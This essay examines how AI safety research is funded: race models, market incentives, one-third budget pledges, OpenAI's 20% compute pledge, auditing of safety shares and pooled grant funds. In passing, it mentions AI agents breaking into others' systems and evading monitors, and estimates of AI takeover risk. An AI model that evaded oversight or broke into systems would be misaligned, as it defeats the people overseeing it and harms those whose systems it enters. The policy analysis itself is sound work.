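However, a shared danger can restrain rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or pause while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, and when the risk is high, constant racing is no longer stable. Neither company pays for the safety knowledge, so the model cannot explain who would fund it. But funding it would have an extra benefit, because faster safety progress shortens the time a company must wait for safety to catch up, which makes restraint easier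 to sustain. Secrecy makes restraint harder, since a company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Most of this reasoning is theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and added that a company might invest more in safety because an unsafe release could damage its reputation. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout describes one study that found more pollution control in concentrated industries, and later work that contradicted it.

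### A model of safety spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out when competition raises safety spending and when it lowers it. The model has one provider of a language model and at least two firms that build products on it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over an access fee, chooses how much safety training to add, and decides how much to produce. Everyone maximises profit:

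provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − provider's safety training

firm's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − firm's own safety training

Accidents become rarer as safety training accumulates, with diminishing returns. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

cost = a + b / E^β, where E = k + n^ρ

Here *k* is the firm's own safety training, *n* is the provider's, and *E* is their combined effect. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data. Training cannot remove the cost *a*. The cost of having too little training is *b*, and *β* determines how quickly more training reduces it.

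A firm adds training until another unit saves no more than it costs. If *λ* is the price of a unit and *A* measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, the firm aims for a total effect of

E = (β × A × b / λ)^(1/(1+β))

and makes up whatever the provider has not supplied. Suppose the target is 8 and *ρ* is ½. If the provider chooses *n* = 16, its training contributes 4 and each firm adds 4. If the provider raises *n* to 36, its contribution rises to 6 and each firm cuts its own to 2. The total is still 8. A grant for the provider's training would then save the firms money without making any product safer.

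The provider tends to do too little because it has to bargain over the value it creates. Its training helps every firm, but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. While the firms still add training of their own and pay by subscription, Tsoy's formula for the provider's choice is

n = (m × φ × ρ × λ / λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

where *m* is the number of firms, *φ* is the provider's bargaining power and *λₚ* is its price for a unit of training. The level that maximises the whole industry's profit has the same formula without *φ*. With ten firms, equal training prices, *ρ* = ½ and *φ* = ½, the provider chooses 6.25, a quarter of the best level of 25. The firms would gladly pay for more, but they bargain separately and nobody arranges it. In this example the products end up equally safe either way, because the firms fill the gap, but ten firms filling it separately costs more. Fees charged by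 the token make the provider invest even less.

Competition between the firms has the opposite effect. A firm that reduces its accident costs can take customers from its rivals, so each firm trains more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. In Tsoy's equations, with five firms, a product similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* = 1, the firms' target is about 53% above the industry's ideal, but about 3% below an ideal that also counts customers' gains from cheaper products.

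But more competition can also reduce safety training. Adding firms shrinks each one's sales and therefore its return on training, so total safety training falls at first. Once there are enough firms, training becomes so profitable for the provider that it does more than the firms would have done, and the total rises. With two firms, making the products more alike shrinks profits, which lowers the firms' target until similarity reaches about two-thirds. Beyond that, competition for customers outweighs the effect of lower profits, and the target rises.

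Tsoy's results are useful for ordinary product failures, but they don't apply easily to the research that governments worry about most. The model excludes catastrophic risk, and it treats safety as more training data, with no uncertainty about whether a method exists. It counts harm to outsiders only if the firm is fined or its reputation suffers. The basic model also has no competitors who could copy the provider's safety methods.

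### Work that customers reward

The travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives correct answers. Trout makes the same argument about "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact. Hallucinations cause frequent small accidents and slow adoption in fields such as finance, so a developer that eliminated them would gain a large advantage. Customers also reward some kinds of resistance to misuse, because a shop does not want strangers to trick its chatbot into insulting people or promising refunds. The shop has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, because it would be no more likely than anyone else to suffer from an attack.

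Other work has little private return even if it is very valuable:

- **Methods for future systems.** A way to control AI systems far more capable than today's does nothing for this year's sales, and the company that pays for it may not survive to use it.
- **Verification.** Techniques that let an outsider check a developer's claims are worth most once there is an agreement to check. A developer that pays for them early mainly makes itself easier to inspect.
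- **Negative results.** If five developers would each spend $4 million on a monitoring method that does not work, the first to fail could save the others $16 million by publishing. It would gain nothing itself, and its rivals would lose less time.

Trout offers some evidence that companies neglect such work. OpenAI disbanded its team studying the control of superhuman systems, and journalists have reported that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the question listed biased decisions among its examples, the same share wanted more, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part of safety research. That is a lot to infer from a change in wording, and the respondents were not judging any company's budget.

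Developers do publish some research with little commercial value. Their staff may care about it, and it may help with recruitment or with regulators. Developers may also fund safety work to protect a shared reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear companies realised that they were "hostages of each other", since one operator's failure could turn the public against all of them. They eventually built an unusually effective system of self-regulation, with federal regulators as a check. But when the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging information began to emerge, other plant owners pressed for a settlement. A shared reputation may therefore lead companies to spend money on keeping accidents quiet as well as on preventing them. It is also a public good among the companies, so the least careful can free-ride on the rest.

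### How far safety research is a public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether the concept fits AI safety. For safety research, the fit depends on what the research produces. A published method for detecting deception fits well because any developer can use it without preventing others from doing so.

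A secret safety method can protect as many people as a public one, but only where its owner chooses to use it. Economists call this a club good. Tsoy's provider produces one, since its safety training benefits every firm that pays for access and no one else. Some results are of little use to other companies even when they are public. A filter that a company has tuned to its own model's mistakes may be useless for another model, and the company has a strong incentive to pay for it. Public money for such work would mostly replace what the company would have spent anyway.

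Other results of safety research also speed up capabilities. Developers have heavily refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, because it also improves their products. When such a method spreads, the danger it creates may spread too.

Gan's model also implies that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, developers publish late and only in part, and publishing also helps foreign rivals, so this is closer to a thought experiment than a policy.

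Even a freely available safety method protects the public only if developers use it. If nine developers filter weapons protocols from their training data and a tenth releases an unfiltered model, anyone looking for the protocols will use that model. Paying for research on filtering doesn't ensure that every developer adopts it.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Liability is the natural remedy when harm falls on outsiders, because it makes the company that caused the harm pay for it. It works best when victims can identify that company and the company can pay. In the earlier example, a developer worth $50 billion could cover at most a tenth of the damage, which is why Trout favours compulsory insurance. Shifting liability from one company to another may achieve nothing. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider recovers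 the cost through higher fees and safety spending stays the same.

Spillovers, the benefits that research brings to people other than its developer, justify a subsidy. Suppose a method costs $100 million and is worth $60 million to its developer and $300 million to everyone, including the developer. A grant of just over $40 million is enough to get it built, and anything more only adds to the developer's profit. The developer knows the $60 million figure and has a reason to understate it, so a funder will often pay too much. The funder should at least require publication, because otherwise the other $240 million of benefit may never reach anyone.

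Joint funding suits research that costs more than any one beneficiary would gain from it. The four companies that would each save $50 million from a $100 million method could pay $25 million each and save twice what they paid. It is easiest to arrange in areas of mutual interest, such as shared data filters. Joint funding is also the obvious solution for the ten countries, but they need a way to stop members from leaving once the others have paid.

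None of these does much about the race for a lead. A developer that takes a grant still gains as much as before from being first, so a common rule that binds every competitor is a more direct remedy. In Gan's model, restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged.

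A government can impose such a rule on the companies within its borders, but the United States and China would have to agree to one because no authority can impose it on them. They would also need to be able to check each other's compliance, using verification methods that companies have little reason to develop.

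## Pledging a fixed share of research budgets

Only a government can impose a binding limit on capability research. A pledge to spend a fixed share of research budgets on safety is easier to start, because companies can adopt one without waiting for a law, and if they all pledge the same share, none falls far behind by taking part. Scientists made two proposals of this kind in October 2023, both for a share of one third.

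### Two versions of one third

The first proposal came from the dialogue at Ditchley Park. The second came from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published a week before the Bletchley summit. Six people signed both texts, which may be why readers often treat them as one proposal, but they differ on who pays and what counts toward the share.

The dialogue's signatories addressed "leading AI developers", a handful of companies, while the paper addresses "major tech companies", which could include a firm that spends heavily on AI research without training a frontier model. Under the dialogue's wording, governments should fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profit groups, so money for a government's own AI safety institute would not count. The paper proposes that "public funders" commit a third of their AI research budgets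 and does not restrict who receives the money. However, this proposal comes at the end of a list of technical problems, so it is doubtful that a study of AI licensing would qualify.

The dialogue's statement differs between its two languages. The English text that CHAI published calls for developers to spend a third of their AI research and development budget "on AI safety", while the Chinese text calls for a third of research funds to go to AI safety *research*. A developer could count the cost of running its content filters under the English wording, but hardly under the Chinese. The paper's category, "safety and ethical use", is broader still. Its list of problems includes reducing bias and building in the values of the many populations that AI will affect, so a project on unfair hiring software would count.

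Neither text gives a reason for choosing one third. The only hint in the paper is that safety funding should be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but a company that spends a third on safety and the rest on capabilities is spending twice as much on capabilities. Equal funding would require half the budget, and Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement spending on AI safety*. A third may have been what all 24 authors could accept, though that is a guess. In Mukherjee's *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, Bengio said that AI was progressing much faster than the precautions, which is a reason to spend more but doesn't explain the choice of a third. The revised version of the paper that *Science* published in 2024 kept the one-third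 figure.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), is one of the few attempts to derive a share. (ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models. The post puts the strongest public model at 169.) Safety often accounts for 20–30% of the capital costs of nuclear power stations, and the post uses the midpoint. The analogy is weak because a nuclear builder's safety budget mostly buys equipment that engineers already know how to make, so it is a poor guide to the cost of finding methods that nobody has yet.

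### What a developer with $10 billion would owe

A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on research: $7.5 billion on compute, $2 billion on staff and $0.5 billion on everything else. It already devotes 6% of its compute spending and 15% of its staff spending to safety.

| Base of the pledge | Size of base | One third | Existing safety spending | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research | $10 billion | $3.33 billion | $750 million | $2.58 billion |
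| Compute only | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $450 million | $2.05 billion |
| Staff only | $2 billion | $667 million | $300 million | $367 million |

The company would owe five times as much on the widest base as on the narrowest. The base also affects the kind of research the company would do. At $500,000 a person, the staff-only shortfall would pay for about 730 more researchers, but they might have very little compute. Under the compute-only rule, the existing 600 safety researchers would have to use more than five times as much compute, and they would probably choose compute-heavy projects even if others were better. A base of all research spending avoids both problems but is the hardest to audit.

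The company could also meet the target without running any new experiments. Say it already spends $800 million on monitoring its own AI agents, $300 million on protecting its models from theft, $900 million on training models with human ratings and $600 million on reliability tests. If it relabels all $2.6 billion as safety spending, its safety total rises from $750 million to $3.35 billion, just over a third of its research budget. It could also shrink that budget by reclassifying $4 billion of large training runs from "research" to "production". It would then owe only $2 billion, and relabelling about half of the $2.6 billion would be enough.

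An honest company can bring safety to one third of its research budget in two ways. It can move $2.58 billion from other research to safety, which cuts the other research by 28%. Or it can leave that research alone and add $3.88 billion of new safety spending, for a total research budget of $13.88 billion. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of the compute it uses, so a 28% cut in that compute slows it by about 15%, while adding new safety spending doesn't slow it.

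Gan asks whether customers lose less, for the same reduction in risk, when a company takes extra safety compute from the compute that serves them or from capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service now. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will eventually free. His answer depends on how the company divides its compute. For one frontier developer, which spent most of its 2026 compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers, he finds that customers lose less when the compute comes from capability research. A pledge that fixes only the safety share leaves this decision to the company, which has commercial reasons to protect both uses.

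### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made its own pledge in July 2023, three months before the scientists' proposals. It announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, who numbered about 25.

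*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about six people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. The sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote under his own name after resigning that it had at times been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start.

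OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and described an approach with more emphasis on testing models under development. In a letter to American senators later in 2024, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20% of the compute to AI safety, and denied having promised it to the Superalignment team. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which presented the team and the compute together. A commitment to AI safety as a whole is also much easier to meet than a commitment to one team.

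The original wording was ambiguous in any case. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth. If the compute secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, the first reading would give the team 80 units over four years and the second would give it 20.

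The base was also fixed at its July 2023 level. If the company's compute doubled every year, it would have 800 units in the fourth year, and the team's share would be 2.5% with 20 units, or 0.6% on the 5% reading. OpenAI could therefore have claimed to have kept a pledge that most people understood as 20% of its compute while giving the team less than 1%.

The four years from the announcement end in July 2027, so if OpenAI could deliver most of what it pledged late in that period, it had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team. The former staff's account seems to me...

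the more credible one, since Leike put his name to part of it and OpenAI's letter disputes who was to receive the compute. But only the company's allocation records could settle the matter.

### Shares that companies report

Anthropic has since published its share, 6% of research compute, but has not pledged a fixed share. It has suggested that other developers publish comparable numbers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, but acknowledges that no standard method exists.

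The news report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) imprecisely described the 6% figure as a share of the company's computing resources that went to "safety monitoring". The figure is a share of research compute, and it covers safety work, of which monitoring is only one kind. If research takes half of a company's compute, 6% of research compute is 3% of the total.

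Monitoring is also the spending that a company could most easily count as safety research to meet a pledge. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all research, every 100 units of research would require 20 units of monitoring, which would be a sixth of the total. The company would be halfway to one third before it paid for any safety research. The monitoring may well be worth its cost, since it could catch an agent breaking into someone else's systems. But running a monitor is a safeguard, while research would mean finding out how agents evade it and building a better one.

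A company can also pledge a percentage of something other than its research budget. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund could support non-profit groups, payments to particular populations and work on AI's effect on jobs. The commitment does not oblige the company to spend more on safety research.

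### What an enforceable share needs

An enforceable pledge needs a definition of safety research that a company cannot stretch to cover other work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their own work and most research will probably mix the two. To largely avoid the question, it proposes requiring each developer either to devote a minimum share of its compute to "transparent" safety research, publishing the results and nearly all the code, or to donate that compute to non-profit safety groups.

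Requiring developers to publish the safety research they count toward the pledge removes most of their reason to pass off capability research as safety research. Suppose a capability experiment costs $10 million and would earn its developer $30 million if the result stayed secret, but only $8 million if rivals learned it. If the developer counted the experiment as safety research, it would have to publish the result and would lose $2 million instead of gaining $20 million.

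The group acknowledges that the rule has drawbacks. Developers would keep their production code out of experiments they had to publish, so the research might use systems less like the ones in production. Auditors could approve redactions, but each one would restore some of the opportunity to cheat. Some results, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, would also be dangerous to publish before developers had fixed the weakness.

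The group would start the minimum at 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rules were working. These are shares of all compute, not just research compute. The full proposal reserves 70% for outside customers, leaving 30% for research. The 25% for safety would then be five sixths of research compute, a far stricter demand than the one third the scientists called for.

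The accounting standard would have to specify how to price a company's own compute, what period to measure and how to count work that serves both safety and capability. Anthropic's 6% excludes such mixed work. If work that served both equally took another 10% of research compute, the company's safety share would be 6% under its own method, 11% if it split the mixed work evenly and 16% if it counted all of it as safety. A full year is a better period than a week, because a company can choose a flattering week or schedule its safety experiments for the week being measured.

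An auditor could check a developer's total compute more easily than the share used for safety research. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains that compute is easy to measure because a chip performs a known number of operations per second. Outsiders can already estimate some of the split, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five large developers use for research and for serving models. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell training from inference, the running of a finished model. But a training run for a safety experiment may look just like one for a new product. To tell them apart, an auditor needs the project records and probably has to talk to the staff. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, which should be enough if the evaluators can also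 publish their findings.

Missing the target must also cost more than meeting it. The hypothetical developer would rather pay a $100 million fine than move $2.58 billion into safety. A better penalty would make it pay outside researchers the whole shortfall plus a surcharge. A pledge with that penalty is close to a levy, so a company that wanted to avoid a levy might prefer to keep its pledge voluntary.

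### Spending or results

Even a perfectly audited share measures effort rather than results. If two developers have equal research budgets, and one solves a problem for $500 million while the other spends $3 billion and fails, the second does better under the rule. Governments could instead require evidence that a system is safe before a company deploys it, and let the company decide what work that requires.

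The scientists wanted both. The dialogue's signatories said developers should show regulators, during training and before deployment, that their most advanced systems would not cross agreed red lines. Bengio and colleagues would require companies to show that their plans keep risks below an acceptable level. They also give the best reason not to rely on such a requirement alone, which is that nobody yet knew how to make advanced autonomous systems safe or how to test their safety properly. A regulator who demands proof under those conditions must either block every such system or accept weak evidence. Accepting weak evidence seems more likely when a great deal of money depends on the decision.

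The AI Futures Project considers risk limits better than fixed spending shares if governments can run them well. Under its proposal, independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would cap it. A company could then stay under the cap by using a slower but safer design, which a spending share does not encourage. The group's illustrative cap on the risk of irreversible AI takeover averages about 1% a month per company. With three companies at that level, the combined risk reaches about 40% after 17 months. The group acknowledges that this is enormously high, but it puts the risk of an unrestrained race at 75%.

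Risk limits also have weaknesses. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked. A breach of a compute share is easier to prove than a breach of a risk limit. The group also thinks that risk limits may do too little for long-term research, since a company can pass this month's assessment without working on the systems of five years from now. This is the strongest argument for keeping a spending share alongside them. Gan's results partly support keeping one. In his model, fixing a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, unless the safety work also advances capability.

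Some proposals make the share conditional. IFP, an American think tank, suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Once a company crossed one, it would have an incentive to move resources into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. The LessWrong post's 25% would likewise apply only at a certain capability score. Companies may accept such a promise more readily because it costs them nothing today. But safety research takes time, and a company that waits for the threshold before hiring people and building tools will have few results when it needs them. A modest share that starts now and rises at the threshold would avoid most of that delay.

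## Grant funds shared by governments, companies and foundations

A company that keeps a promise to spend a fixed share of its research budget on safety still picks the projects itself. It gives up some of that choice in a pooled fund, where several funders pay into one grant programme and outside researchers are chosen through a common selection process. The British government's Alignment Project is a well-documented example, although its funding is less pooled than it first appears.

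### From £15 million to sixty grants

The UK government launched the project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million) and put its AI Security Institute in charge. According to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first backers included two British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). They also included Canada's safety institute, the research organisation CIFAR, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and three private funders: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Researchers could get a grant of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in AWS computing credits, or venture capital if they ran a company.

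In February 2026 the total rose to £27 million (about $36 million). The new backers were OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's safety institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the whole fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcements give no figure for any other single backer's contribution, except the AWS credits. They also omit the British taxpayer's share, so outsiders cannot calculate how much private money each public pound attracted.

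The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and nearly 60% of those shortlisted. The funded projects come from eight countries. In one, LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In another, a group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep deployed AI systems under control.

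Grants in this round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average was £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the sixty projects, or about £367,000 in cash if £5 million of the total was AWS credits. The announcements don't make clear which is right. In February the UK AI Security Institute described the £27 million as available, but its publication *The Alignment Project* says the first round awarded it.

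Neither word means that researchers have received the money. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. A £450,000 grant spread evenly over 18 months pays out £25,000 a month, so sixty such grants would have paid out £9 million after six months.

The UK AI Security Institute and the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August the project's website said, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The £120 million the government announced for the institute in October could pay for another round.

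It is too early to judge the research, because the institute's account of the first sixty projects describes plans but no findings. The institute had recommended that projects last between six months and two years, so grants announced in February 2026 may produce their main results as late as 2028.

### Who chooses the projects

Institute staff have the most influence at the start. Staff members called research sponsors judge the first, short applications under the rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). About 700 of roughly 800 applications failed at that stage. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results. At fifteen minutes each, 800 applications would take 200 hours, or a full week for five people. Fifteen minutes is enough to discard an irrelevant proposal but probably not to assess an unfamiliar mathematical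 idea.

Shortlisted researchers then spend about a month improving their proposals with a sponsor. The sponsor does not sit on the panel that assesses the final version, which should stop staff from promoting projects they helped to write. A selection board makes the final decision.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each of the project's funders to review and score full applications by its own criteria. The institute doesn't explain in its guidance how those scores affect the result, who sits on the selection board, or whether a funder can have a seat.

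It also doesn't say whether a funder may earmark money for a topic or a country, but other rules suggest that something close to earmarking is possible. Only some funders accept applications from companies, and the grant agreement is between the researcher's institution and "the funder(s)". The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that the government's own agreement is standard and not open to negotiation, but that other funders may set different terms. The institute also recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, much less than for the programme as a whole. The arrangement looks more like a shared application form for separate funds than a single pooled fund. Canada could in principle pay only for Canadian projects, and the list of winners wouldn't show it.

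OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it gave its money through Renaissance Philanthropy and did not influence the existing selection process. This is believable because the full applications were due four months before OpenAI announced the grant. A company that joined before the next call for proposals would have more opportunity to shape the topics.

The project's advisers are supposed to guide its research focus, and some have ties to organisations with an interest in the outcome. Zico Kolter was already on OpenAI's board when the fund launched, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted, and Bengio founded one of the organisations that won a grant. There's no sign that either man influenced a grant, and a small field will always have such overlaps. Still, the institute promised applicants only that it would consider conflicts of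 interest, and didn't explain how it would handle them. It could publish the board members' names and recusals with almost no effort.

### Who sees and owns the results

Researchers own what they produce, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it. The licence is "sub-licensable", so the project can pass those rights to others. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't say whether the backers count as part of the project under the licence. If they do, a developer that contributed could use a patented safety method for free while its competitors had to negotiate for it; otherwise, the developer gets the same rights as everyone else.

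The institute decides case by case whether to restrict publication, depending on the project and the source of the money, so researchers have no general guarantee that they can publish. It told applicants to check a funder's requirements before releasing results. Venture investors may want to keep commercial information private, and some restraint is sensible for research on breaking safeguards. But a funder that sees a result early can start using it before others, and the guidance neither grants nor rules out such access. Researchers' dependence on company money is a problem well beyond this fund, but a rule that every backer sees results on the same day as the public, except for urgent security flaws, would remove one source of suspicion.

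### A fund run by the companies, and a call run by a foundation

Two years earlier, on 25 October 2023, the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, announced a smaller pooled fund. The AI Safety Fund had more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Packard and McGovern foundations, Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). The announcement does not list each company's share either.

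The AI Safety Fund was originally run by the Meridian Institute, an organisation separate from the funders, and advised by a committee of outside experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the companies' industry body, has managed the fund directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*. Researchers who want to criticise a member company's model now apply to an organisation that the company helped to found. This makes it harder to show that grant decisions are independent, even if the decisions themselves are unaffected.

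The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in November 2024 and its second set in December 2025, according to Granted AI, a database of funding opportunities. It chose the second set from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind issued a call for research on the safety of many AI agents interacting with one another. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Together they are offering up to $10 million, with awards due in autumn 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The call covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of groups of agents, the systems agents use to identify and trust each other, and ways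 to monitor agents after deployment. This work would help fill the gap in published research on agents.

Schmidt Sciences manages applications to the multi-agent call, and each funder can attach conditions to the projects it pays for, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. One condition already public is that overheads, such as buildings and administration, may not exceed 10% of a project that Schmidt Sciences funds. A university with $250,000 of overheads on a $1 million project would have to find $150,000 elsewhere. The Alignment Project covers all eligible costs, including overheads that directly support the research. Two equally good projects in the call could therefore cost their universities different amounts, depending on which funder picked them.

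The call also shows how funders can influence research less visibly, by setting the agenda. Its organisers took inspiration from three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. A funder that writes the research agenda has little need to interfere with the panel, because the agenda already excludes most of the projects the funder would not want. The subject is still a good one, and funders naturally pay for what they think matters.

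| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2025 | October 2023 | June 2026 |
| Money | Over £27 million (about $36 million), available | Over $10 million, initial commitment | Up to $10 million, offered |
| Manager | British AI Security Institute | Meridian Institute, then Frontier Model Forum | Schmidt Sciences |
| AI and cloud companies paying | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, AWS | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google | Google DeepMind |
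| Scope | Alignment and control | Models already deployed | Many interacting agents |
| First awards | February 2026 | November 2024 | Due autumn 2026 |

The three funds total about $56 million since October 2023, some of it in computing credits and some not yet awarded. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic alone spent at least $270 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026. Pooled grants are still a minor source of money for AI safety, though they may matter a great deal to a university group that couldn't otherwise pay for a postdoctoral researcher.

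### A standards body that exists only as a plan

The largest developers have discussed a much more ambitious joint institution. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. The government would supervise the body and industry would pay for it, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

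By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to start an AI safety body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had approached the former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan about running it and were still considering whether it should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It was still a plan as of 25 September. OpenAI has confirmed the talks and says it will pursue voluntary standards "with or without government support", according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

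CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes Hassabis as writing that the money should be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of compute. Press reports of the plan give no budget and no formula for dividing the cost. They describe a standards body that would set benchmarks and help with tests, but they don't mention grants to outside researchers. It would therefore be a poor substitute for the Alignment Project even if it were well funded.

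How the cost was divided would affect who could join. If the body cost $200 million a year and four members paid equal shares, a small developer would owe the same $50 million as Google. Newcomers could more easily afford shares based on revenue, but the largest companies might then expect more votes. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination, so Meta would probably enjoy any benefits without paying.

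### What pooling saves, and what it costs

The most obvious benefit to researchers is that they write one application instead of several. Suppose the Alignment Project's short form takes two working days and the full proposal fifteen. Then 800 short forms and 101 full proposals take about 3,100 days of researchers' time, or 52 days for each grant awarded. If three funders ran the same process separately and everyone applied to all of them, researchers would spend over 9,000 days competing for the same amount of money.

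A pooled fund lets a small or late funder use reviewers it could not easily recruit. OpenAI could add £5.6 million to the Alignment Project without designing a programme, and an Australian agency could support work abroad without learning how to vet a foreign university. For the multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences has to establish that each foreign recipient qualifies for charitable funding under American law, which can take 90 days if nobody has done it before. A pooled fund can do this once for several funders, which grantmakers working alone cannot.

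The evidence is mixed on whether having many funders slows down grants. The AI Safety Fund needed about a year to make its first grants. The Alignment Project had more backers and received eight times as many applications as the AI Safety Fund's second round, but it announced its winners in less than seven months. Its lead organisation already had staff, a grants portal and a standard contract. Speed probably depends more on having one organisation that can act without waiting for the others than on the number of backers.

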